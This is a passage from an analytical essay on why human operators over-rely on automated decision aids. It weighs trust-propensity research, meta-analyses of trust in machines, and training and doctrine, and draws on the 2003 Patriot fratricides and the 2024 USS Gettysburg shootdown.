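A more specific idea is the "perfect automation schema", the belief that machines either work perfectly or are useless. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues (2023), in *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale*, describe it as high initial expectations and little forgiveness after a failure. Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues built the first questionnaire for it in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (2015), with separate scores for high expectations and all-or-none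 thinking. Researchers had suggested that people who hold the schema lose more trust than others when a machine makes an error.

On this account, the same operator could over-rely on an aid and later under-rely on it. An operator with high expectations accepts the aid's labels unchecked until it visibly mislabels an airliner as a bomber, and then ignores the aid even when it is right. If nobody discovers the error, the over-reliance continues.

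The evidence links trust to high expectations of automation more than to all-or-none thinking. F-16 pilots with high expectations placed more trust in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over the controls to stop an aircraft flying into the ground, but all-or-none thinking was not related to their trust. Two studies with a simulated robot gave the same result. The pilot findings are rare evidence from military users, but they concern opinions of a system that acts by itself and do not show much about whether pilots would accept a wrong recommendation. Another experiment found that participants trusted a supposed human expert more than a supposed AI, and forgave both equally after failures. This suggests that people in general do not hold the schema, even if some individuals do.

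### Do high scorers accept more wrong advice?

The dispositional view predicts that operators who score higher on a trust-propensity questionnaire beforehand will accept more wrong advice from an automated aid, even when all the operators have the same training and orders and the aid makes the same mistakes for each of them. Rival views, which attribute over-reliance only to the aid's apparent reliability or only to training, workload and rules, predict no relation between questionnaire scores and differences among these operators. Experimenters also have to count how much right advice each operator accepts, because someone who accepts more of both may be using the aid better.

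Surveys cannot test whether trusting people over-rely on machines, even when they find that disposition strongly affects trust. *Trust in AI Revisited* surveyed 97 employees of a large Swiss bank and found that propensity to trust shaped both how trustworthy they considered AI and how much they trusted it, while beliefs about its performance did not significantly predict trust. The employees reported their attitudes and intentions, but the study did not observe them using the system.

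*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) came much closer to the right test. In this online experiment, 223 dermatologists judged whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant, saw an AI's verdict on each, and could then revise their own. They knew that the AI was about 80 per cent accurate, but did not learn which 5 of its 24 verdicts were wrong until they had finished. The researchers measured propensity with Jessup's six items about "technology". This choice may understate the effect of propensity if more specific wording predicts better.

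In 569 cases the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. The doctor gave in to the AI in 82 of them (14 per cent). Doctors with a higher propensity to trust trusted the AI more, and doctors who trusted it more gave in more often. Multiplying the two links gives an effect of 0.030 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.007 to 0.056). A doctor who scored one point higher on the five-point propensity scale would therefore give in about 3 percentage points more often, or 17 per cent of the time instead of 14.

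High scorers also made better use of good advice. Each extra point of propensity raised the share of initial errors that doctors corrected on the AI's advice by about 2.5 percentage points. The average doctor had about six opportunities to be corrected and between two and three to be misled, so an extra point would lead to about 0.16 more corrections and 0.08 more mistakes over the 24 images. More trusting doctors would make very slightly fewer errors overall, because dermatologists as a group took up only 10 per cent of the corrections on offer. Whether the extra trust is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which in air defence might mean shooting down an airliner or letting an attacker through.

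The causal chain is also less certain than it looks from the confidence interval. The trust questionnaire asked about a system the doctors had already used, so deferring to it may have raised their trust, not resulted from it. Küper and colleagues had planned to test all the traits in one model, but it fitted the data badly, so they analysed each trait separately. However, propensity to trust had similar effects in an earlier experiment by Küper and Krämer, in which members of the public matched art images to periods.

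Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, used harder conditions. The team, which included a researcher from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, asked 295 members of the public to decide whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction, supposedly from an AI for some participants and from people for the others. Half of the predictions were wrong. Participants in the AI group agreed with 76 per cent of the right predictions and 45 per cent of the wrong ones.

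The researchers summarised performance with *d′*, a measure on which 0 means guessing and 3 is close to perfect. The AI group averaged 0.87. In that group, *d′* was 0.19 lower for each one-point increase in favourable attitude to AI, while the group with human predictions showed no such effect. If the loss fell equally on right and wrong predictions, people would accept about four more of every 100 wrong predictions and three fewer of every 100 right ones. The effect appeared only for disagreement with negative statements such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister", so it may reflect a lack of suspicion more than a readiness to trust.

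Propensity to trust other people was unrelated to *d′*, but it did predict response bias (*b* = −0.05). Pearson and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to call faces real. However, they defined hits and false alarms by whether the prediction was right, so a lower score would be a sign of agreeing with the predictions more often, right or wrong. Participants who said they always used the predictions did score lower than those who said they ignored them. If this second interpretation is right, one more point of propensity goes with accepting about two more wrong predictions in every 100.

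These rough estimates come from different tasks and questionnaires, but in all of them each extra point of trust propensity on a five-point scale goes with two to four more acceptances per 100 pieces of wrong advice. Effects of that size are easy to miss, which may be why propensity did not predict reliance on AI in two earlier studies cited in *Adjust for Trust* (2025).

People also follow advice they distrust, which is harder to reconcile with the dispositional view. In one experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants who received feedback rated an unhelpful assistant at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet followed its advice on 61 per cent of the final trials. Choosing warier people would not prevent this kind of over-reliance, because these participants were already wary of the assistant.

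## The view that operators respond to how reliable the machine seems

Whether soldiers accept a machine seems to depend more on the machine's record than on the soldiers' personalities. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) describes two American cases. A bomb-disposal unit named its robot Sergeant Talon and gave it promotions and Purple Hearts for its work. SWORD, a robot that the military sent to Iraq in 2007 to support combat operations, was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to be safe.

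On this view, operators judge how good a machine is from what they see it do and what others tell them, and they rely on it accordingly. They over-rely on it when it seems better than it is, or when it is right so often that they stop looking for its errors. The view is attractive because a machine's accuracy is the most relevant thing to know when deciding whether to accept its advice. It also fits the workplace findings, in which perceived ability had the strongest correlation with trust (0.67).

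### Meta-analyses of trust in machines

Hancock and colleagues found 29 studies of trust in robots, published between 1996 and 2010. They sorted the influences on trust by whether they came from the robot, the human or the environment, which covers the task and the team. Ten papers had usable correlations. Eleven compared groups, and for these the researchers calculated *d*, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations.

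| Influence on trust | Correlation (95% interval) | Studies; people | *d* (95% interval) | Studies; people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, all factors | 0.24 (0.16 to 0.31) | 8; 882 | 0.67 (0.48 to 0.85) | 8; 1,119 |
| Robot's performance | 0.34 (0.25 to 0.43) | 5; 607 | 0.71 (none given) | 2; 554 |
| Robot's other attributes | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) | 5; 686 | 0.47 (0.28 to 0.65) | 8; 1,119 |
| Human | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.19) | 7; 727 | −0.02 (none given) | 2; 202 |
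| Environment | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 4; 645 | 0.47 (0.23 to 0.71) | 5; 609 |

Performance includes reliability and false alarms, and the other attributes include the robot's personality, its closeness and how human it looks. The two methods agree well on performance, since a *d* of 0.71 between equal groups corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33. Hancock and colleagues concluded that the robot, and above all its performance, had the strongest association with trust. They also wrote that the interval for environmental correlations includes zero, but in their table it runs from 0.02 to 0.20.

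There is too little evidence on the human side to support much of a comparison. The two experiments behind the figure of −0.02 found effects of 0.01 and −0.88. These average to −0.02 only if the first gets about 97 per cent of the weight, so the figure in effect comes from one study. The human category also includes training, workload, experience and self-confidence as well as personality, so 0.09 is not an estimate for trust propensity. Hancock and colleagues list propensity among the subjects that too few studies had covered, and warn against concluding that human characteristics are unimportant.

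Hancock and colleagues' figures for performance have problems too. Chance explains only about 3 per cent of the variation among the five correlational studies, so the true correlation probably differs a lot from one setting to another. The interval of 0.25 to 0.43 makes it look more settled than it is. Nearly all the studies measured trust only once, with a questionnaire, after the person had dealt with the robot. Hancock and colleagues also left out studies of decision aids, on the grounds that robots move about and act at a distance, so the best-known evidence that performance matters more than the person includes nothing like an identification aid.

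*A Meta-Analysis Of Factors Influencing The Development Of Trust In Automation* (Schaefer, Chen and colleagues, 2016) later filled that gap by covering automation of all kinds. It analyzed 63 correlations from 16 studies and 164 pairwise effects, which are differences between two groups or conditions, from 30 studies. Trust had a much stronger average correlation with machine factors (0.41) than with human factors (0.16). The average pairwise effects were nearly equal, at 0.53 standard deviations for machine factors and 0.49 for human factors. There were too few studies of the environment to calculate an average.

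The correlations therefore support the claim that the machine matters more than the person, but the comparisons between groups barely do. This may be because researchers can compare trained with untrained people, or busy with idle ones, and such differences may affect trust more than personality does. There is also less evidence than the number of effects suggests, because each study supplied more than five pairwise effects on average, and results from the same participants are not independent.

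Newer work has given human factors more weight. *Evolving Trust in Robots*, an update of the 2011 analysis, confirmed that all three categories influence trust. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2021), which drew on 65 articles, likewise found that human, machine and contextual factors all predicted trust, including some unrelated to how well the AI performs. The human effects found in 2011 may have been weak partly because there were so few studies. In *Trust in AI*, a talk to the US National Academies, Hancock (2021) said that reliability "remains critical" but called the rigorous research on trust in AI "threadbare".

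Yu's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, analyzes a larger set of 120 studies published up to April 2023. The correlations below are corrected for questionnaire noise.

| Influence on trust in AI | Correlation (95% interval) | Studies; people |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived ability of the AI | 0.70 (0.61 to 0.79) | 8; 2,389 |
| Attitude to technology | 0.65 (0.37 to 0.93) | 8; 2,603 |
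| Belief that important others favour using the AI | 0.57 (0.49 to 0.65) | 9; 3,497 |
| Propensity to trust others | 0.25 (0.09 to 0.41) | 12; 3,413 |
| The AI's performance | 0.24 (0.18 to 0.30) | 68; 24,906 |

Perceived ability correlates with trust almost exactly as strongly as it does among people at work, but performance correlates with trust no more strongly than propensity does. The correlation for performance falls to 0.15 in experiments (29 studies) and 0.14 in studies that measured trust by behavior (13 studies), although Yu's formal tests did not find either drop significant. The figure for propensity is less certain, because its interval is wide and Yu found that it changes substantially depending on how missing questionnaire reliabilities are filled in.

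Trust seems to follow how able people think a machine is much more closely than how able it is. Part of that gap may be an artefact of measurement. Yu notes that some trust questionnaires include questions about whether the AI seems reliable, and people who answer nearly the same question twice will produce a high correlation between trust and perceived reliability. Part of the gap may also come from disposition, if people's propensity to trust affects how they see a machine's record.

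The low figure for performance also depends on what experimenters compare. An experiment that sets a 60 per cent accurate aid against a perfect one will find a larger effect than one that sets 90 per cent against 95. Experimenters decide how much reliability varies, but not how much propensity varies among their participants. Correlations of 0.24 and 0.25 therefore do not show that the two are equally important at a console. If every operator in a battery has the same aid, its reliability cannot explain why one operator checks fewer labels than another, but a change in its reliability could explain why the whole battery checks fewer than it did last year.

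### How good performance lets errors through

An operator at an air-defence console also has to watch the radar, answer the radio and keep a log, so checking the aid's labels takes time from other work. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency, meaning too little monitoring of a machine, occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. After a long run of correct labels, checking is the obvious task to drop. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, which applies this research to medicine, describes people as least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending.

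More errors can go uncaught with a more reliable machine if its operator checks it less. Suppose one aid mislabels 100 of every 1,000 aircraft, and its operator checks 90 per cent of the labels. If checking a wrong label always reveals the error, 10 errors go uncaught. A better aid mislabels only 20, but its operator checks just 20 per cent of the labels, so 16 errors go uncaught.

Checking a better machine less often is sensible up to a point. A check is worth making as long as the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the cost of the check. If accepting a wrong label is 10,000 times as bad as spending a minute on the radio, the operator should keep checking until errors are rarer than 1 in 10,000. No run of correct labels that an operator is likely to see can establish that. If the aid errs with probability *p* each time, independently, the chance of *n* correct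 labels in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

If a machine mislabels a proportion *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* labels falls below 5 per cent once *np* exceeds 3. After 200 correct labels in a row, an error rate as high as 3/200, or 1.5 per cent, is still plausible, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000. An operator who stops checking after 200 is relying on the machine far more than the evidence justifies, and need not be unusually trusting to do so.

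People also seem to give recent outcomes extra weight. In *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, participants steered a simulated farm vehicle by hand while an imperfect system warned them of collisions. The more recent the system's errors were, the less reliable people judged it and the less they trusted it. An aid that failed often in its first month and has run well since will therefore tend to seem more reliable than it has been overall.

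*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

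These drops are far larger than any effect researchers have linked to propensity. However, all the readers saw the run of correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that run from the authority that any AI product might have had. A comparison group that saw errors from the start would help.

Attention may not be the whole explanation either. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. As the theory predicts, participants missed errors when the software gave no alert and acted on clinically wrong alerts. But harder tasks and interruptions did not make either failure more common, although the researchers had expected them to. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, so always ignoring the software would have done harm too.

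### False alarms and missed threats

Operators can behave differently with two equally accurate aids, depending on which errors the aids make. Suppose an aid sounds an alarm whenever it detects a hostile aircraft. If an operator acts on the alarm, researchers call this compliance. Studies of alarms often reserve the word "reliance" for when an operator gets on with other work because the aid is silent.

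Many false alarms give an operator reason to doubt the system's alarms but not its silence, while several misses give reason to doubt its silence but not its alarms. *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006) based a model on this difference, using experiments in which people flew a simulated drone while searching for targets and monitoring the aircraft's systems. It also left open the possibility that a false alarm is easier to notice than an alarm that never sounds.

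Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tested this by making missed collisions and false alarms equally noticeable. Their 68 participants monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid that was prone to one error or the other. Trust fell by a similar amount with both unreliable aids, but participants complied with alarms more often when the aid was prone to misses, and relied on its silence more often when it was prone to false alarms.

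This is some of the best evidence for the view that operators respond to the machine. If a general readiness to trust determined their behaviour, compliance with alarms and reliance on the aid's silence should rise and fall together. Instead, they moved in opposite directions depending on the aid's errors. The result matters for air defence because designers have to choose where to set the alarm threshold. An aid that seldom misses an attacker will label more airliners hostile, and a crew used to this may dismiss a real attack. If the aid seldom gives false alarms, the crew is more likely to act on the rare alarm that is wrong.

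Operators do not always judge each machine separately, though. Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, had people monitor two drones while managing a collision-avoidance aid. When one drone was unreliable, people also trusted and used the other less, although it worked perfectly. Similarly, a crew with an erratic radar display might come to doubt a good identification aid. The crew would be responding to how reliable the equipment seems but would still misjudge the aid.

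### Which features officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged between 36 and 55. The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which people judge descriptions whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate the effect of each feature separately. Officers imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. Each officer rated nine versions of the technology on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust. Lushenko rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25.

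| Feature | Compared with | Change in stated trust |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level of civilian deaths | 0–2 deaths | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| Use for gathering intelligence | Use for strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |

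Precision raised trust, as the reliability view predicts, but by less than half a step. Civilian deaths had a much larger effect, and they could be counted as a sign of poor performance. Regulation is harder to treat as a matter of performance because it does not change how accurate the system is, yet it had nearly as much effect as precision. Neither where the system operated (on the ground, in the air or in space) nor which other countries had adopted it made a clear difference.

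The officers had reservations. One wanted accuracy above 95 per cent before trusting a strike system that had no human to hold accountable. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", which sounds more like a disposition than a response to evidence.

The experiment compares systems rather than officers, so it does not test whether trusting officers differ from wary ones. The officers were also told how precise each system was, whereas an operator has to work that out. Lushenko writes that the attitudes probably carry over to other levels of war, but he declines to make sweeping generalisations in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. The officers rated their trust in imaginary systems, and none had to accept or reject a recommendation.

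### When operators cannot see the errors

One objection is that operators in combat often get late feedback or none, and in the experiments on unhelpful AI assistants, people without feedback did not adjust their reliance. Operators who cannot see the machine's record can hardly base their reliance on it.

The objection is strong against the idea that reliance follows actual accuracy. It is weaker against the claim that reliance follows how reliable a machine seems, because operators can mistake a lack of reported errors for a good record. Suppose an aid mislabels 20 aircraft in 1,000 and the operator checks 10 per cent of the labels, finding about two of the errors. Based on the checked labels alone, the aid is right 98 per cent of the time. But an operator who counts every unchecked label as correct will put it at 99.8 per cent. If the operator then checks less, they will find fewer errors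 and the aid will seem even more reliable. Late feedback could therefore produce over-reliance in people of any disposition.

Operators also get less feedback about some errors than others. A radio check reveals within a minute that an airliner has been wrongly labelled hostile. But few operators would think to check an aircraft labelled friendly, so a hostile one may be discovered only if it attacks. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* mentions a similar pattern in medicine, where people are reportedly most inclined to accept a machine's advice when the advice is that a case is normal.

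Operators can also learn about a machine from other people. Hancock and colleagues mention military robots that were never taken out of their boxes, often because they already had a bad reputation. Lushenko describes trust "by proxy", which comes from watching how others deal with a machine, and adds that leaders set the norms that govern whether subordinates adopt it. Yu's correlation of 0.57 for the opinions of important others is consistent with this, although it comes from only nine civilian studies.

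This second reply preserves the view but weakens it. If a gunner believes an aid is accurate because an instructor vouched for it, the gunner is responding to the instructor, and the aid's real error rate affects that belief only if the instructor knew it.

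## The view that training, workload and command rules decide reliance

An instructor who vouches for an identification aid to a gunner is usually repeating official doctrine. Armed forces also decide how long operators train, which drills they repeat, how many people share the work, and whether the machine may fire without human approval. On the institutional view, those decisions determine how much operators rely on a machine, so a trusting person and a wary one in the same post would act much alike. Reliance should therefore differ widely between units with different training and rules, but only slightly between people in the same unit.

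The best-documented case for this view is Patriot, the US Army air-defence system that shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen.

### Two aircraft taken for missiles

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station in a van. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) explains that the computer works out each object's altitude, speed and path, classifies it, and shows the result as an icon. The battery also sends aircraft a coded "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically. *Patriot Wars*, by Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

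The first shootdown happened at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, when a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado that had just begun its descent towards its base in Kuwait. The missile killed both of the Tornado's crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. It appeared to be heading straight for them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired after an IFF query got no reply.

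The British inquiry found many contributory causes. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit an aircraft coming in to land. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the air. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

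The list also included doctrine and training. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and "trust the Patriot system". This crew was fully trained, but its training had focused on generic threats instead of Iraqi ones, and on recognising attacks instead of false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators took a similar view of the crew's conduct. They found no negligence and thought the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement.

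The time the crew had is less certain. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at under ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but the difference matters because a minute is long enough to make a call over the relay, while ten seconds is hardly enough to read the screen. The British summary does not name the mode either, but its description of the crew launching the missile suggests semi-automatic mode.

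After this, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley writes that units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which investigators later traced to radar interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptors had their own seekers and, with no missile to find, homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. UPI (2003) reported that White's last e-mail home had named American Patriots among his main worries.

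The two cases involve different kinds of reliance. The crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong classification and acted on it, which is an error of commission. On Hawley's account, nobody decided to fire in the F/A-18 case. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. A readiness to trust could have made the director take the false track seriously, but it does not explain why an order to prepare set off a launch. The order had that effect because of the combination of settings commanders had chosen.

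Hawley's account of what happened next also supports the institutional view, but only weakly. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence, and they launched nothing more during the war. Within days, a rule had changed what crews could do, while their personalities presumably stayed the same. However, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the crews might have held fire anyway.

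### Teaching operators to trust

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". If the Army taught every operator to trust Patriot, that training could explain why some of them did, even if they were not trusting by nature.

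The Board accepted that a heavy missile attack would need that kind of operation, because people could not keep up. But in Iraq, Patriot units engaged only 9 ballistic missiles over 30 days, in a sky that saw about 41,000 coalition flights. Suppose, for illustration, that the system recognised every real missile but also labelled one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile. Crews would have seen 41 false missiles and 9 real ones, so a missile label would have been wrong 82 per cent of the time. In an attack by 1,000 missiles, with the same number of friendly flights, it would have been wrong only 4 per cent of the time. A level of trust that was well calibrated for the heavy attack could therefore be far too high in Iraq, and an operator taught a single drill would have had no reason to adjust it.

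Reliance also had benefits in Iraq, which an inquiry into the two shootdowns alone would not show. The Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the nine missiles did any damage.

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air-defence school, asked the Army Research Laboratory how the branch had got into this position. Hawley's team at the laboratory spent the summer and autumn reading the boards' documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

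According to Hawley, engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where aircraft and missiles mix and mistakes are easier to make. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, official guidance was against using automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles with apparent success. The Army grew confident in the mode, and afterwards it used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

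A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Hawley reports that operator training and procedures never reflected these findings. Training rewarded smooth performance of fixed routines, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's board of inquiry said that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley added that operators need several years to become competent, and that the Army's personnel system tends to move them on before then.

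The work itself made the problem worse. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, describe how automation turned air-defence operators into supervisors, who no longer control the process from moment to moment. Supervisors tend to lose track of the situation, and their skills fade. Vane described the workload as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. The experiments on complacency mostly involve people who are too busy to check a machine, whereas a Patriot crew had almost nothing to do for most of a shift and then far too much.

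Hawley concluded from this that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Suppose that 10 of every 100 tracks labelled as missiles are really friendly aircraft. In automatic mode, all 100 lead to launches unless someone intervenes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator who follows the drill and cannot tell a false track from a real one authorises the same 100 launches.

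Making operators more suspicious would not solve the problem. An operator who refused to fire on a fifth of the tracks, without knowing which were false, would on average spare 2 aircraft and let 18 missiles through. To spare aircraft without letting missiles through, the operator needs information the machine lacks, such as where friendly aircraft are landing or which kinds of track the software gets wrong. Training and communications supply that information. Wariness might prompt an operator to look for it, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had few sources to consult.

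Hawley wrote the first version of *The Human Side of Automation* in 1992, as a warning against using Patriot in automatic mode, and says an investigator told him it had predicted everything that went wrong in Iraq. An explanation written eleven years beforehand deserves more credit than one devised after the event, but that version was unpublished, and the story of its reception comes from Hawley. He also concedes that specialists like him are good at predicting what kinds of error will occur but poor at predicting when or how many. His theory is therefore little help in predicting which crew will make a mistake, or when.

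### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS

We cannot tell from a single system what would have happened under other rules, so *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET study (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), compares Patriot with AEGIS, the US Navy's shipboard equivalent. Both track threats by radar and guide missiles towards them, and can do so with varying degrees of human involvement.

| Division of work | AEGIS | Patriot |
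|---|---|---|
| A person identifies each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| The system identifies tracks | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification mode |
| The system picks out threats and a person fires | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement mode |
| The system fires unless a person stops it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode |

The two services used these options differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because ballistic missiles leave very little time for decisions. The Navy preferred people to decide. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when the ship's system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual gave crews roughly the warning that the Tornado crew needed, that the IFF equipment might well be malfunctioning.

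Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that the Army's choices biased its operators towards relying on the machine, while the Navy's biased its operators towards relying on their own judgement. They report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken engagement. Asking for human consent therefore does not prevent over-reliance if the rest of the organisation encourages people to give it.

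The comparison is a good illustration but a weak test, because the Army and Navy differ in much besides their rules. A ship's combat centre has a larger team than a Patriot van, and the two services recruit and promote different people, so their crews' personalities could also differ. The study also does not compare error rates, which would require counting how many friendly aircraft each system tracked and how many false threats its crews faced. Those counts matter because Patriot operated in exceptionally crowded skies in 2003.

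The contrast also overstates how different the Navy's doctrine was. Under the same 1991 manual, a crew that is short of time and receives no correct IFF reply "must assume that the contact is an enemy". The crew that shot down the Tornado had little time and no reply, so a naval crew following this rule might well have fired too.

Naval crews have also made lethal errors, including that of the USS *Vincennes*. A more recent case looks much like the Patriot ones. On 22 December 2024, the AEGIS cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile fired by Yemen's Houthi forces. Both crew members ejected and survived. A second missile narrowly missed another jet. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation, which found that the ship's IFF and data link had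 been failing for some time and that the sailors on duty did not know the IFF was out. The ship had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with its carrier group. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the officer in charge of the battle watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first reports of the engagement.

The investigators blamed too little practice together and a failure to follow proper steps, which fits the general claim that training and procedures matter. But the case counts against the narrower idea that a preference for human decisions protects a crew. The Navy also held the ship's captain responsible, because his decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. On the official view, an individual could have done better within the same institution.

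### Decisions made years before the crew sat down

Some of the causes precede training. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, traces military accidents to the way governments buy software. Under the usual "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators try it only near the end, when basic changes are expensive. Ding argues that this leads to confusing displays, hazards that nobody notices because no operator has used the system realistically, and known hazards that nobody fixes. Hawley told Ding about an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

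Patriot's identification failures belong mostly to the last group. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted IFF mode had performed badly in many training exercises, and it was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it. Ding adds that operational tests had shown Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, yet neither the software nor the training changed. He traces the problem back to 1985, when Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, won a contract to modernise the software.

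Ding disagrees with Hawley about how much training could have achieved. He thinks that even experienced operators would probably have made little difference, because they would have had too little time and information to overrule the machine. The British findings support both of them. Narrower software criteria might have prevented the false classification, as Ding would expect. But the inquiry also thought that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, and a crew trained on false alarms might have waited. Waiting is dangerous when the missile is real, so the value of better training depends partly on how long the crew had to decide.

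Ding also points out that boards of inquiry tend to consist of military operators who would rather not implicate senior procurement officials, so they examine the crew rather than the design process. But his own cases have a similar weakness, because three of the four are accidents and the only success is a planning tool for the 2021 Kabul airlift, a single mission of a very different kind. He also relies heavily on Hawley for the Patriot case, as do Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, so their agreement with Hawley is weaker evidence than three separate investigations would be.

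### What the inquiries leave open

Inquiries begin after something has gone wrong, so they examine the crews that fired and rarely those that did not. Up to 62 Patriot units took part in the war, 40 of them American. If all the American crews had learned to trust the system, that alone cannot explain why a few shot at friendly aircraft and the rest did not. The rest may never have faced a convincing false track, or may have had working radios.

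Some crews did face false tracks, though. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), an article about a *60 Minutes* investigation, quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battery. Riggs said that operators were seeing incoming missiles that did not exist or were really American aircraft, and were wondering whether to believe the computer. None of the published inquiries compares the operators who held back in such moments with those who fired, as investigators would have to do to find out whether disposition mattered.

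Riggs's account also gives reason to doubt that "trust" is the right word. When Vane spoke of an "absolute trust in automation", he was inferring an attitude from what crews had done. Nobody measured their trust, and a crew can follow a drill while doubting the screen. If many operators did have doubts, the case for the institutional view would be stronger, because orders and time pressure would have produced reliance even without trust.

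Questionnaires would not have settled the matter in 2003 anyway, because two shootdowns are too few to show whether propensity made a difference. Suppose propensity matters about as much as in the workplace studies, so that an operator who over-relies has a 55 per cent chance of being above the median in propensity. The chance that the key decision-makers in both shootdowns were above the median would then be 30 per cent, against 25 per cent if propensity made no difference.

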